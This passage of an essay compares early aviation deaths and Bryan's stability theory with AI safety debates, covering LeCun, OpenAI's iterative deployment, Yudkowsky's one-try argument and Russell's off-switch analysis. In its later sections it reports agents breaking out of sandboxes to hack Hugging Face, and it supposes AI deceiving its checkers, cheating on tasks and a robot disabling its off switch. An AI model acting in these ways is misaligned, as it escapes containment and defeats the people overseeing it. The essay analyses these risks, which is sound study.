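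Wienke reports in *Windkanal-Untersuchung des Lilienthal-Gleiters* that air leaking through the cloth strongly affected the measured forces. The team therefore brought the wing closer to the original shape and measured the glider again in 2018, with both porous and sealed cloth. The resulting paper, *Wind Tunnel Testing of Otto Lilienthal's Production Aircraft from 1893* (Wienke, Raffel and Dillmann, 2021), is much more cautious than the press releases of 2016. It still calls static stability an "open question" that the tests were meant to resolve.

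Later flights have given the finding some support. Markus Raffel, a DLR engineer, built a copy of the monoplane and glided more than 70 metres in it from a Californian dune. A few weeks before those flights, a gust had lifted him four metres in one second. The nose pitched up, the glider stopped in the air and sank like a parachute, and he landed on his feet and then his knees. Raffel (2018) credits the design of the wings and tail for the soft landing, and says the most important lesson is to know when not to fly. The incident began much as Lilienthal's accident did, but at a far lower height.

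Even in calm air, the pilot of Lilienthal's large biplane had little margin above the lowest speed at which it could carry him. For *Flying Qualities of Otto Lilienthal's Large Biplane*, Raffel, Wienke and Dillmann tested a replica on a vehicle driven along a runway. With a 68 kg pilot, the speed for the best glide was only about a quarter higher than that minimum. In later free flights, the replica's pilots avoided strong gusts because they judged their roll control too weak to handle them.

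### Dives, broken parts and the missing control

People who knew the gliders in the 1890s worried about a different accident, a forward dive that happened when the wind struck the wings from above. Lilienthal warned Wood against this above all, and Wood calls it the most common disaster for novices. This is consistent with the replica tests, because Dillmann's safe range also has a lower limit, at about minus 16 degrees. The glider stayed stable on its own within that range, with the dive at the lower end and the stall at the upper end.

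Lilienthal's tail may have protected him better against a dive than against a rising nose. Wright describes it as free to fold upward, with a stop that kept it from folding downward. In a dive, air presses on the tail from above, the stop holds it in place, and the pressure raises the nose. But when the nose rises and air strikes the tail from below, the tail can fold upward, so it does little to push the nose back down.

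Wood advised throwing the legs forward to stop a dive. By a simple weight-shift calculation, this would make the dive steeper, because it moves the centre of gravity forward. Raffel reports that Lilienthal gave the opposite instruction for raising the nose, which was to move the legs back. Perhaps Wood leaned back as he swung his legs. Either way, a buyer who learned to fly from Wood's article could have learned the wrong reflex, and a theory of lift would not have corrected it.

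Wilbur Wright suspected in 1901 that Lilienthal and Pilcher might both have died because their machines were too weak. This now looks unlikely for Lilienthal. Raffel, Wienke and Dillmann showed that the biplane could carry more than 240 kg, although they had replaced some of the willow in the wings with pine and the bracing wires with steel cables. A worn part may still have failed in the glider that crashed, but its nose rose until the machine stopped in the air, as one would expect in a stall.

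That leaves control, and Lukasch found that weight shift provided too little of it. Lilienthal seems to have been looking for something better. *Wind tunnel and flight testing of Otto Lilienthal's Experimental Monoplane from 1895* (Raffel, Weinhold and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 1895 he built and flew an experimental monoplane with a rudder, wings the pilot could twist, and flaps on the front edge that automatically countered pitching. On the day he crashed, he was still using his ordinary monoplane, which had none of these features.

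### Pilcher, Selfridge, Lefebvre and Ferber

Percy Pilcher was a young British engineer who had learned from Lilienthal and steered by the same method. On 30 September 1899 he was demonstrating a glider to members of the Aeronautical Society when it collapsed, and he died two days later. Boyd, Roberts and Owens (2024), in *Stability in theory, in the laboratory and in the air*, attribute the accident to a structural failure of the tail. Bridge engineers already knew how to make a light frame stiff, which would have helped him. Chanute had applied their methods to a biplane glider three years before the crash, and Wright reports that Chanute's machines flew without accident, though they met stronger winds than earlier experimenters had dared to fly in.

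Thomas Selfridge, a US Army lieutenant, was Orville Wright's passenger at Fort Myer, Virginia, on 17 September 1908. One of the two propellers split, began to vibrate and struck a wire that braced the rudder. The damaged rudder threw the aeroplane out of control, and it dived into the ground. Selfridge became the first person to die in an aeroplane crash, and Orville was badly hurt. The Wrights understood very well how much thrust a propeller should give, but they did not know how long this one would last, which depended on the wood and the vibration.

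Eugène Lefebvre, who had flown at the Reims air meeting in August 1909, was the second person killed in a powered aeroplane, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge*. On 7 September his French-built Wright biplane dived into the ground from a few metres up at Juvisy, near Paris. Either a jammed control or a pilot's mistake would explain the dive. Of the four later deaths, this is the one in which a lack of stability most likely played a part. The Wrights' aeroplanes were unstable in pitch and needed constant correction, so a brief lapse close to the ground could be fatal. But the Wrights had accepted that instability in return for strong control, and a designer who wanted a steadier aeroplane could already have built one.

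Ferdinand Ferber died at Boulogne on 22 September 1909 when his biplane ran into a ditch and turned over, and the engine crushed him. Ferber, a French artillery officer with a good grasp of mathematics, was one of the few fliers who had taken a serious interest in the new theory of stability, but the theory had no bearing on his accident.

### Pénaud's tail

Alphonse Pénaud explained the principle behind stability in pitch in print in 1872, long before any of these deaths. Suppose that a glider's wing meets the air at 6 degrees and its tail at 2, that the turning forces balance, and that lift is roughly proportional to the angle. If a gust raises the nose by 2 degrees, the wing's angle goes from 6 to 8 degrees and its lift grows by a third, while the tail's angle goes from 2 to 4 and its lift doubles. The machine's overall lift therefore moves backward and pushes the nose down. If the nose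 drops by 2 degrees instead, the wing loses a third of its lift and the tail loses all of it, so the nose comes up again.

Boyd and colleagues say that among the early builders of gliders with tails, including Lilienthal, only Pénaud clearly understood what the tail did, and that his understanding was qualitative. He could show which way the glider would tend to turn, but not how quickly it would recover or how large a gust it could survive. If the replica is a good guide, the tail on Lilienthal's glider worked up to 16 degrees, whether or not Lilienthal could have explained it.

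### What Bryan and Williams calculated

George Hartley Bryan, a mathematician at Bangor in Wales, had been interested in the stability of flight since about 1894. Magraner and Martinez-Val (2014), in *The birth of airplane stability theory*, write that the death of his friend Pilcher prompted him to study it in earnest. Bryan and his student William Ellis Williams published their analysis in 1904. They considered a glider that moves only in a vertical plane and wrote one equation each for its forward motion, its vertical motion and its rotation in pitch. The pioneers' calculations were missing the third equation.

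Bryan and Williams then supposed that something had slightly disturbed a steady glide. If the disturbance changes with time t in proportion to e^{λt}, it dies away when λ is negative and grows when λ is positive. (For an oscillation, λ is a complex number and the sign of its real part decides.) The possible values of λ are the solutions of

$$\lambda^4 + B\lambda^3 + C\lambda^2 + D\lambda + E = 0$$

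The coefficients depend on the glider's mass and how it is distributed, on its speed, and on how the air's forces change when the glider speeds up, slows down or pitches. The English mathematician Edward Routh had already found the test to apply. Every disturbance dies away if B, C, D and E are all positive and

$$D(BC - D) - B^2E > 0$$

If E is negative, a disturbance can grow without oscillating, as when the nose rises and keeps rising. The last condition rules out swings that get larger each time.

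The equations give two kinds of swing. In the fast one the glider pitches about its centre of gravity, typically with a period of between about half a second and six seconds. In the slow one it trades height for speed and back again, while its angle of attack hardly changes. The engineer Frederick Lanchester called this slow swing the phugoid, and in 1908 he published an approximation for its frequency, from which the period is

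$$T = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\pi V}{g}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At Lilienthal's 14 metres per second this gives 6.3 seconds, so his average glide lasted for only about one and a half swings. Practice in such short flights could hardly have revealed a slow swing that was gradually getting worse. In this respect the theory could have told him something that thousands of glides would not.

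Williams tested the results with paper gliders. He fixed magnesium wire to each one, lit it, threw the glider and photographed the trail through a rotating slotted disc. The disc broke the trail into dashes, from which he could work out the speed. The photographs agreed with the theory, at least for models. They showed the slow swing and the fast swing, and in a glider that failed the test for stability, the fast swing grew.

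### Whether the calculation would have saved anyone

Bryan blamed Lilienthal's death on the inherent instability of the glider. In about 1910 he wrote to his college's council that "some at least of the fatalities could have been prevented" if builders had received the results sooner. That claim is hard to support for the five deaths here. A stability calculation would not have helped with Pilcher's tail, Selfridge's propeller or Ferber's ditch, and the cause of Lefebvre's dive is unknown.

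The calculation might have falsely reassured Lilienthal. It describes small disturbances of a steady glide, in which the air's forces change in proportion to the disturbance. If Dillmann's measurements are right, a correct calculation could well have shown that the normal glide was stable. It would not have shown that the stability ended at 16 degrees, because the forces stop changing in proportion to the disturbance when the wing stalls.

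A simpler piece of theory could more plausibly have saved Lilienthal. He needed to compare the turning force of a strong gust with the largest one he could produce by moving his body. He could have found out on the ground how little his legs could do if he had used the missing equation for turning forces, which is elementary mechanics, and measured how the centre of pressure moved on his wings. He mostly lacked the measurement, which could have given him a rule about which days not to fly.

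### Why builders did not use the equations

Bryan and Williams recommended applying their method to every new flying machine before trying to fly it. But the method needed numbers that nobody had. Bryan told the Aeronautical Society in December 1903 that knowledge of the air's resistance and of the centre of pressure was "very unsatisfactory", and that the problem of stability would remain unsolved until someone did the experiments.

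In the meantime he and Williams used formulas for flat plates. This was a serious limitation, because as the angle of attack increases, the centre of pressure moves backward on a flat plate, which helps stability, but forward on a curved wing. A builder who applied the flat-plate figures to a curved wing could have concluded that a dangerous machine was safe. *Referee's report by Horace Lamb* (1903) recommended that the Royal Society publish the paper but called its fundamental assumptions "provisional".

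Aeronautical readers gave the paper a lukewarm reception. Ferber was an exception, and in 1904 Bryan left him the next problem, stability in roll and yaw. By early 1906 Bryan had decided that Ferber's analysis was very inaccurate for aeroplanes. He was also annoyed that the National Physical Laboratory, the British government's research laboratory, was slow to supply wind-tunnel measurements.

Bryan published a full treatment, *Stability in Aviation*, in 1911. It covers motion in all directions, and engineers still use its equations with few changes. Magraner and Martinez-Val point out that Bryan simplified the problem by ignoring the wing's effect on the air reaching the tail and by assuming that the lift of the wing and tail grows equally fast with angle, which makes an aeroplane look more stable than it is. Anyone using the book to approve a new machine would have needed a generous safety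 margin.

### Deaths and miles flown after 1909

If published theory alone had protected fliers, the accident figures might show some sign of it. A Frenchman, Roger de Pagniat, estimated the deaths and the miles flown for each year from 1908 to 1912. Newspapers in New Zealand printed his figures in January 1914, including the Dominion in *Figures of Flight* (1914) and the Taranaki Daily News in *Aerial Navigation* (1914). The last column divides the miles by the deaths.

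| Year | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1909 | 27,500 | 3 | 9,200 |
| 1910 | 600,000 | 29 (possibly 20) | 20,700 (or 30,000) |
| 1911 | 2,312,000 | 78 | 29,600 |
| 1912 | 12,500,000 | 140 | 89,300 |

These are rough estimates. The 1908 mileage looks too low, since Wilbur Wright flew 76 miles in a single flight on the last day of that year. De Pagniat's figure for deaths in 1910 is hard to read in the surviving newspapers and could be 29 or 20. A 1911 article reproduced in The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself* supports the higher number. It counts 102 deaths since 1908, 64 of them in the first ten months of 1911, which leaves 38 for the three years before. De Pagniat's total for those three years is 33 if the 1910 figure is 29, and 24 if it is 20. No list was fully reliable. Smithsonian Magazine notes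 that European publications often reported well-known American pilots dead when they were alive.

The French Aero Club gave a more favourable figure for France in 1911, one death per 100,000 kilometres, or about 62,000 miles. The club was arguing that people exaggerated the dangers of flying, so it had a reason to choose a flattering measure. It also reported 2.6 million kilometres of cross-country flying and 30,000 hours in the air, as printed in the Wairarapa Age's *Aeroplaning* (1912). Together these figures imply about 26 deaths, or one for every 1,150 hours. That is far longer than Lilienthal's five hours, though one man is a weak basis for comparison. At that rate, a pilot who flew 100 hours a year would still have had about one chance in twelve of dying that year.

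So the number of deaths rose every year while deaths per mile fell. The rise is not evidence against the theory, since far more people were flying much further. The fall is only weak evidence for it, because miles flown per death at least doubled between 1909 and 1910, before Bryan's book was published and while most builders were ignoring the 1904 paper. The big improvement in 1912 came after the book, but the measurements its equations required were still scarce. Better training and stronger machines are likelier explanations, though structural failure remained a problem for a while. Léon Delagrange died in January 1910 when his wings folded in a steep turn, as Air & Space Magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge* recounts. Longer flights also improve the figures without making anyone safer if most accidents happen near take-off and landing.

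Williams started building an aeroplane in 1909 to collect some of the missing data in the air. He measured the pressure across its wings in flight in 1913, nine years after he and Bryan published their equations.

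## The view that machines come before theory, so use need not wait

By 1913, when Williams measured the pressure on a wing in flight, pilots had flown about 15 million miles. Some AI researchers think technology normally develops in this order, and that anyone who insists on theory first will build very little. The French computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on the neural networks behind today's AI, made the best-known statement of this view in reply to an insult.

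### Alchemy and the airplane

In 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, gave an award talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He complained that researchers did not understand why many of their methods worked and compared the field to alchemy. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting but, more importantly, wrong.

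LeCun listed machines that people built before they understood them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. If he is right, people who wait for the theory before building a machine could wait a very long time, because theorists would have little reason to study the machine until it existed.

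The history of flight supports this reason quite well. Lilienthal's observation that air should leave the rear of a good wing smoothly contributed to Kutta's first paper on lift, and Pilcher's death made Bryan study stability in earnest.

LeCun also thought that the demand for theory had already done damage. A neural network learns by searching for settings that make its errors small, and no theorem guaranteed that the search would find good ones. The networks worked well in practice, but by his account researchers abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs. He compares this to looking for lost car keys under the street light. In flight, Cayley had similarly made progress by ignoring the sine-squared law.

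In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical approaches are important because they speed up the work and fix immediate problems, and he wrote that "math for math's sake won't help." He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems so that researchers could explain to each other why their methods work. Newcomers saw only whole models and had no small building blocks to reason with.

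This request is much more modest than the one LeCun answered. Cayley's whirling-arm tests were simple experiments of the kind Rahimi wanted, and others could use the results without an explanation of lift. One can accept all of LeCun's history and still think Rahimi was right.

### Turbojets and language models

By 2023 LeCun was applying the same idea to safety. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anybody had built one. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise, and that airliners became very safe only through decades of fine-tuning. He thinks AI is in the same position.

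This is a good reply to someone who thinks a long list of imaginable disasters shows that the problem is insoluble. It is a weaker defence of using machines that nobody understands, because the engineers who built turbojets had a lot of theory. Thermodynamics and Kutta's account of lift were already decades old. The engineers still needed trial and error, but they could calculate roughly what would happen at a speed or temperature they had not tried. TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

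LeCun also opposes untested use. In the same interview he imagined someone building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people in it without testing it first, and called that "stupid."

LeCun's statements about current AI are harder to reconcile. In 2026 he has made some alarming remarks about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, though people often cite him as an optimist. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions and that this "might be dangerous." According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview at Davos in January, he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster" and said that nobody can ever guarantee how a language model will behave.

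LeCun gives the reason in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Developers can train a model on the common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, and a model that seemed very clever can produce nonsense when a question differs slightly from those in its training. Lilienthal's tables had the same weakness outside the range of wings he tested. LeCun proposes a different kind of system, which he also described to TIME, with built-in objectives and guardrails that its outputs cannot break.

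In the autumn, he sounded much more relaxed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he was also unworried by recent incidents with AI agents. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun blamed leaky and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable." According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul in October that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

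Perhaps LeCun thinks that language models are unreliable but too weak to do great harm, and that ordinary containment can deal with the rest. That would be consistent, though tuning against dangerous answers is a form of the training whose limits he described to Manyika. The Hugging Face incident also counts against the idea that the models are weak, because agents that he says cannot plan broke into another company's systems.

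His argument about containment is stronger. Pilcher, Selfridge and Ferber all died in accidents unrelated to the missing theory of lift, and the AI incidents may well have equally ordinary causes. But Pilcher's accident happened even though it too was preventable.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

In early 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a fuller argument for learning through use, *How we think about safety and alignment*. It contrasts two pictures of how AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work a person can. In the discontinuous picture, AI systems solve toy problems until one system suddenly changes the world. In the continuous picture, which OpenAI now accepts, the first AGI is just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

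How much caution today's systems deserve depends on which of these pictures is right. If the dangerous system will arrive suddenly, developers can learn little about it from its predecessors. They can only practise for it, by treating each current system as more powerful than it seems. OpenAI writes that it did this in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. If the dangerous system will be only a little stronger than the one before, developers can learn how to make it safe by studying the earlier one, and they learn most from real use. OpenAI concludes that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

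If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company may limit it to trusted users or controlled settings, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. The company also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

That warning matters more than OpenAI suggests. AI's usefulness may well grow in small steps, as in the continuous picture, but safety depends on whether failures also change in small steps, and they might not. Suppose someone had taken the replica of Lilienthal's glider and raised its angle of attack one degree at a time, starting at 2 degrees. At every step up to about 15 degrees, the glider would have tended to right itself. Shortly afterwards it would have pitched up and stalled. Although each change in angle was small, the earlier results would have been a poor guide to what happened two or three degrees later.

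In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, says that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. He adds that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a lot from earlier ones. He also found it strange that the company wanted to rely less on theory when it could use theory and testing together.

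Miles Brundage, the former policy lead in Nolan's title, helped decide how OpenAI would release GPT-2. He rejects the company's account of that decision. In his view, OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, because it released the model in stages and shared what it had learned at each one, and none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He worries more that if the company remembers GPT-2 as a case of needless alarm, people who want to delay a later model will have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will keep releasing models. He calls this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems."

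Brundage seems to be right about GPT-2. The feared misuse did not follow, but nobody could have known that in February 2019, and a staged release was a sensible way to find out. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds that critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately. The company could not have taken it back if the critics had been wrong. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if companies also use it to work out when to stop.

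By October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less confident. He and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had publicly warned that people may be unable to control AI, and 박 reports that this led to talk of slowing its development. Altman's concern suggests that he no longer expects OpenAI to learn quickly enough from each release at the present pace. It is still consistent with the 2025 statement, since a slower pace would give the company longer to learn.

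### Whether delaying a failure makes it worse

A stranger argument for early use starts from deep pessimism. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so anyone who hands it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. The three philosophers suggest that safety measures for AI could work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

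1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

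It follows that we should not provide the safety measure. Someone who favours early release could add that it is better to let AI systems fail while they are still weak. Cappelen and colleagues do not recommend this. They present the argument as a puzzle and mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible response.

They support the first premise in three ways. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can be. Safety also gets much harder to improve as it nears perfection, like hitting a smaller and smaller part of a dartboard, while destruction needs no precise aim. And even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes be ahead, and one such period may be enough for a failure. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if people keep building more powerful systems, but they do not show that people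 have to keep building them or that they can't turn back. LeCun could not use this argument, since he thinks the failures are preventable.

The second premise is false for gliders. If Lilienthal had stalled at 100 metres instead of 15, he might have had room to dive, regain speed and pull out. More powerful AI could likewise help people build better safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is possible but expect the harm to grow on average.

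A more serious problem is that the premise judges the whole future by the first failure. Suppose that failures occur at an average rate of λ per year and that a failure after t years kills ct people, because AI gets steadily more powerful. The first failure then has an expected toll of c/λ, which rises as safety measures reduce λ. But the expected toll of all failures over T years is

$$\int_0^T \lambda\,c\,t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,c\,T^2$$

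and this falls as λ falls. Let c be 10,000 and let failures occur once every two years on average. The first one kills 20,000 people in expectation, and the total over 20 years is a million. If a safety measure halves the rate, the first failure kills 40,000, but the total drops to 500,000. The calculation assumes that humanity survives each failure and learns nothing from it.

Cappelen and colleagues anticipate this objection with an example. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack would then be much bigger. They reply that AI may be different, because the loss of the village might lead the town to improve its defences. On their numbers, the loss would save more lives than it took if it raised the town's chance of escaping by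 about 7 percentage points. That is a small increase, so whether the loss saves lives overall depends heavily on how well people learn from small disasters.

Early fliers had a mixed record of learning from accidents. The tower jumpers learned almost nothing, and Lilienthal flew among thermals a week after a gust had nearly killed him. After 1909, many more people were flying and engineers could inspect the wrecks. The distance flown per death rose nearly tenfold in three years, but annual deaths still rose because people flew much more. Cappelen and colleagues worry about a similar effect in AI, where an appearance of safety could attract money and bring more dangerous systems sooner.

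Even if all four premises held, they would count only against measures that merely postpone failure. Cappelen and colleagues allow that handles fixed to the rock face might be a good idea, since the climber can grab one on her way down. A well-built sandbox is more like a handle than chalk, because it limits what an agent can damage when it misbehaves. Waiting for a theory also differs from chalk, provided that developers don't make their systems more powerful while they wait.

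### Invention before theory and use before theory

LeCun's claim about the airplane is roughly correct, since the Wrights flew without Kutta's theory of lift and most of that theory came later. But it leaves out Cayley's and Lilienthal's measurements, which came well before the airplane. The tower jumpers were the ones who built their machines first, and they made hardly any progress.

LeCun's defense was also narrower than a case for releasing AI products, since he and Rahimi were arguing in 2017 about which methods researchers should use. A network that fails in the laboratory usually wastes some of its inventor's time and computing power, so it makes sense to try methods that nobody can yet explain. This reasoning does not show that a company can release the result to the public. Showing that would require cases in which many people used a machine before its theory existed and came to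 acceptably little harm.

Flight only partly supports this view. Hardly anyone flew in the years just after 1903. Regular airlines began around 1919, when Bryan's book on stability and Prandtl's papers on wings were already in print. Airlines then carried passengers for well over a decade before Gates introduced the neutral point, so the public did fly before engineers had a complete theory of stability. But the engineers already had a working theory of lift, extensive measurements and years of accidents to learn from.

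The steam engine is a better example for LeCun's side. People travelled by steamboat and train for decades before physicists set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Boiler explosions killed many of them, but others kept travelling, and few people today would say steam transport should have waited for the physics. Thermodynamics alone would not have prevented the explosions, which depended on the boiler's strength and how carefully people built and ran it.

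Both technologies spread slowly because each new machine took money and labour to build. Regular passenger service by aeroplane began about sixteen years after the first powered flight, and much of the theory and most of the measurements appeared in that interval, though no one had planned the delay. A company can offer a new AI model to millions of people the day it announces it, so it would have to plan such a delay.

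## The view that understanding must come before dangerous use

Some people think AI developers should deliberately delay wide use of the most capable systems until someone can predict what those systems will do, creating a gap like the one between the first powered flight and regular airlines. Their main concern is that people could permanently lose control of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

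### Green lights before the first flight

Supporters of the most demanding version of this view picture the first AGI as an aeroplane that has never flown, with everyone on board. They want several "green lights" before take-off.

The most important requirement is a theory of flight that is obviously correct and nearly complete, so that someone can predict what will happen when the engine starts. Developers of an AI system would likewise have to know what it will try to do, including in situations unlike those in its training. The theory needs to cover only what matters to the passengers. A developer would not have to predict every sentence a model writes, just as a pilot does not have to predict every eddy behind the wing.

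Before flying, the pilots should also practise on a simulator until they stop crashing it in ways that would have killed them. AI has no safe equivalent, because simulating a computation exactly means running it, so an exact simulation of a dangerous AI is just as dangerous. Before they switch the system on, the developers can still learn what each component is supposed to do, list everything they think could go wrong, and find a way to check each item.

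The flight needs a planned end before the fuel runs out. The fuel stands for the developers' confidence in their theory. An AGI that works on one problem for an hour and then stops has fewer chances to encounter conditions the theory doesn't cover than one that runs for a year.

The runway should be many times longer than the calculations require. For AI, this means safeguards that would hold even if several of the developers' estimates were badly wrong. Lilienthal's glider illustrates how hard it is to judge such a margin. Its best glide and its stall were about 14 degrees apart. At 14 metres per second, a sudden updraught of 3.5 metres per second, which a thermal can produce, tilts the oncoming air by 14 degrees and uses up this seemingly ample margin. The margin has to be large compared with the disturbances, and nobody knows how large those will be for an AGI.

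Ideally, there are also ways to shut the system down or limit the damage after the theory fails. People should have good reason to trust these safeguards and have practised using them.

No company is close to meeting these conditions. The best-known method of making models behave acceptably is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, so the critics who dismiss it as a feature of the user interface go too far. But it doesn't give developers a theory of what the model will do, and it doesn't limit the harm if the model fails.

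### The alchemy argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes "An Alchemy, Not a Science," a chapter on AI companies' safety work. They use the comparison to alchemy, which Rahimi had used to complain about research methods, to argue that the companies are in no position to build superintelligence at all.

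Yudkowsky (2026) writes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that medieval alchemists had many observations and working recipes, but could not tell in advance which new recipes would work because they did not know what was going on inside their mixtures. He admits that metallurgists before the twentieth century were in much the same position, since they made good alloys without being able to predict the crystals inside them. He thinks an AI developer who tinkers with recipes and makes no large claims is like these metallurgists. He reserves "alchemist" for people who promise something far beyond their recipes, as alchemists promised immortality and some companies promise a controllable superintelligence.

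This concession is significant because Cayley and Lilienthal were metallurgists in Yudkowsky's sense, and their measured rules worked well for wings like those they had tested. The alchemy argument is therefore compatible with using machines that nobody fully understands, as long as the users stay near what they have measured and can survive being wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that people in the field can't reliably tell a good safety plan from a bad one. Several companies hope that AI systems will do the research needed to make later systems safe. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve a problem this hard would also be able to deceive the people checking its work. If developers reject every plan in which they find a flaw, they will eventually receive one that is too complicated for them to check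 and may still be flawed.

The supplement also cites LeCun's 2023 statement that nobody would give agency to AI systems as hard to control as those of the time. By 2025, companies were selling agents built on such systems. This is good evidence for setting conditions in advance, because it suggests that developers may cross a limit that an expert thought too obvious to need a rule.

### Why there may be no second try

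An alchemist who ruined a mixture could usually start again, but Yudkowsky argues that the builders of an ASI may not be able to. He compares them with the engineers who build space probes.

The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers built it to accept software updates by radio in case something went wrong after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

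NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month journey and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had learned from earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

With ASI, the argument goes, a failure could kill everyone. People can learn only from failures they survive, so all their experience of failure will come from systems that did not kill them, mostly because those systems were too weak. A system strong enough to kill them will have different abilities from the earlier ones, and it may also recognise that its situation has changed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when the borrower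 can see which sum is worth stealing. The developers' methods must therefore work the first time in conditions nobody has tried, and a rule measured on earlier systems is a poor basis for that.

Gradual progress does not remove the difficulty, though OpenAI's picture of continuous progress might suggest that it does. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes one period in which people can learn from failures and a later one in which "failure kills the observer." However gradual the change, lessons from the first period must still hold in the second. Yudkowsky points out that the German army entered France in 1940 one battalion after another, and the French still had no time to rebuild their defences.

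Yudkowsky denies that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing, though critics often read him that way. The disagreement is about whether they teach enough. AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let developers study deception while it is still easy to catch. If most problems appear early like this, the first dangerous system may have few problems that developers haven't already seen.

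Nobody has measured how much of this carries over to AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers little evidence for its thesis, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds the case unproven. They have a point, because the space probes show that projects with only one try often fail, but not that building an ASI is such a project. A very capable system could also fail in a way that isn't fatal, for example by cheating on its tasks without trying to take power.

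But the case for caution doesn't depend on certainty. "One try" understates the problem in one respect, because surviving the first dangerous system does not make the next one safe. If each new generation of systems had an independent 5 per cent chance of a fatal failure, people would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty generations. Understanding that carried over from one generation to the next could improve those odds.

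### Russell's proposal to change the design

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, is more hopeful that people can build safe AI, but he thinks they must design it differently. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he traces the danger to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage pursuing it. Even a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if it disables its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once someone turns it off.

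Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from what people do. In 2017 he and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked out what this implies for the off switch. Let U be the value of the machine's plan to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value. The machine can carry out the plan, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let the person decide. If the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones, then

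$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

so waiting is at least as good as either alternative. Suppose the plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the person will prevent the bad outcome. The machine therefore leaves the off switch alone because doing so serves its own objective.

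The advantage disappears if the machine is already certain whether the plan is good, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability p, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12p in this example, so the machine does better to ignore a person who is wrong more than a third of the time.

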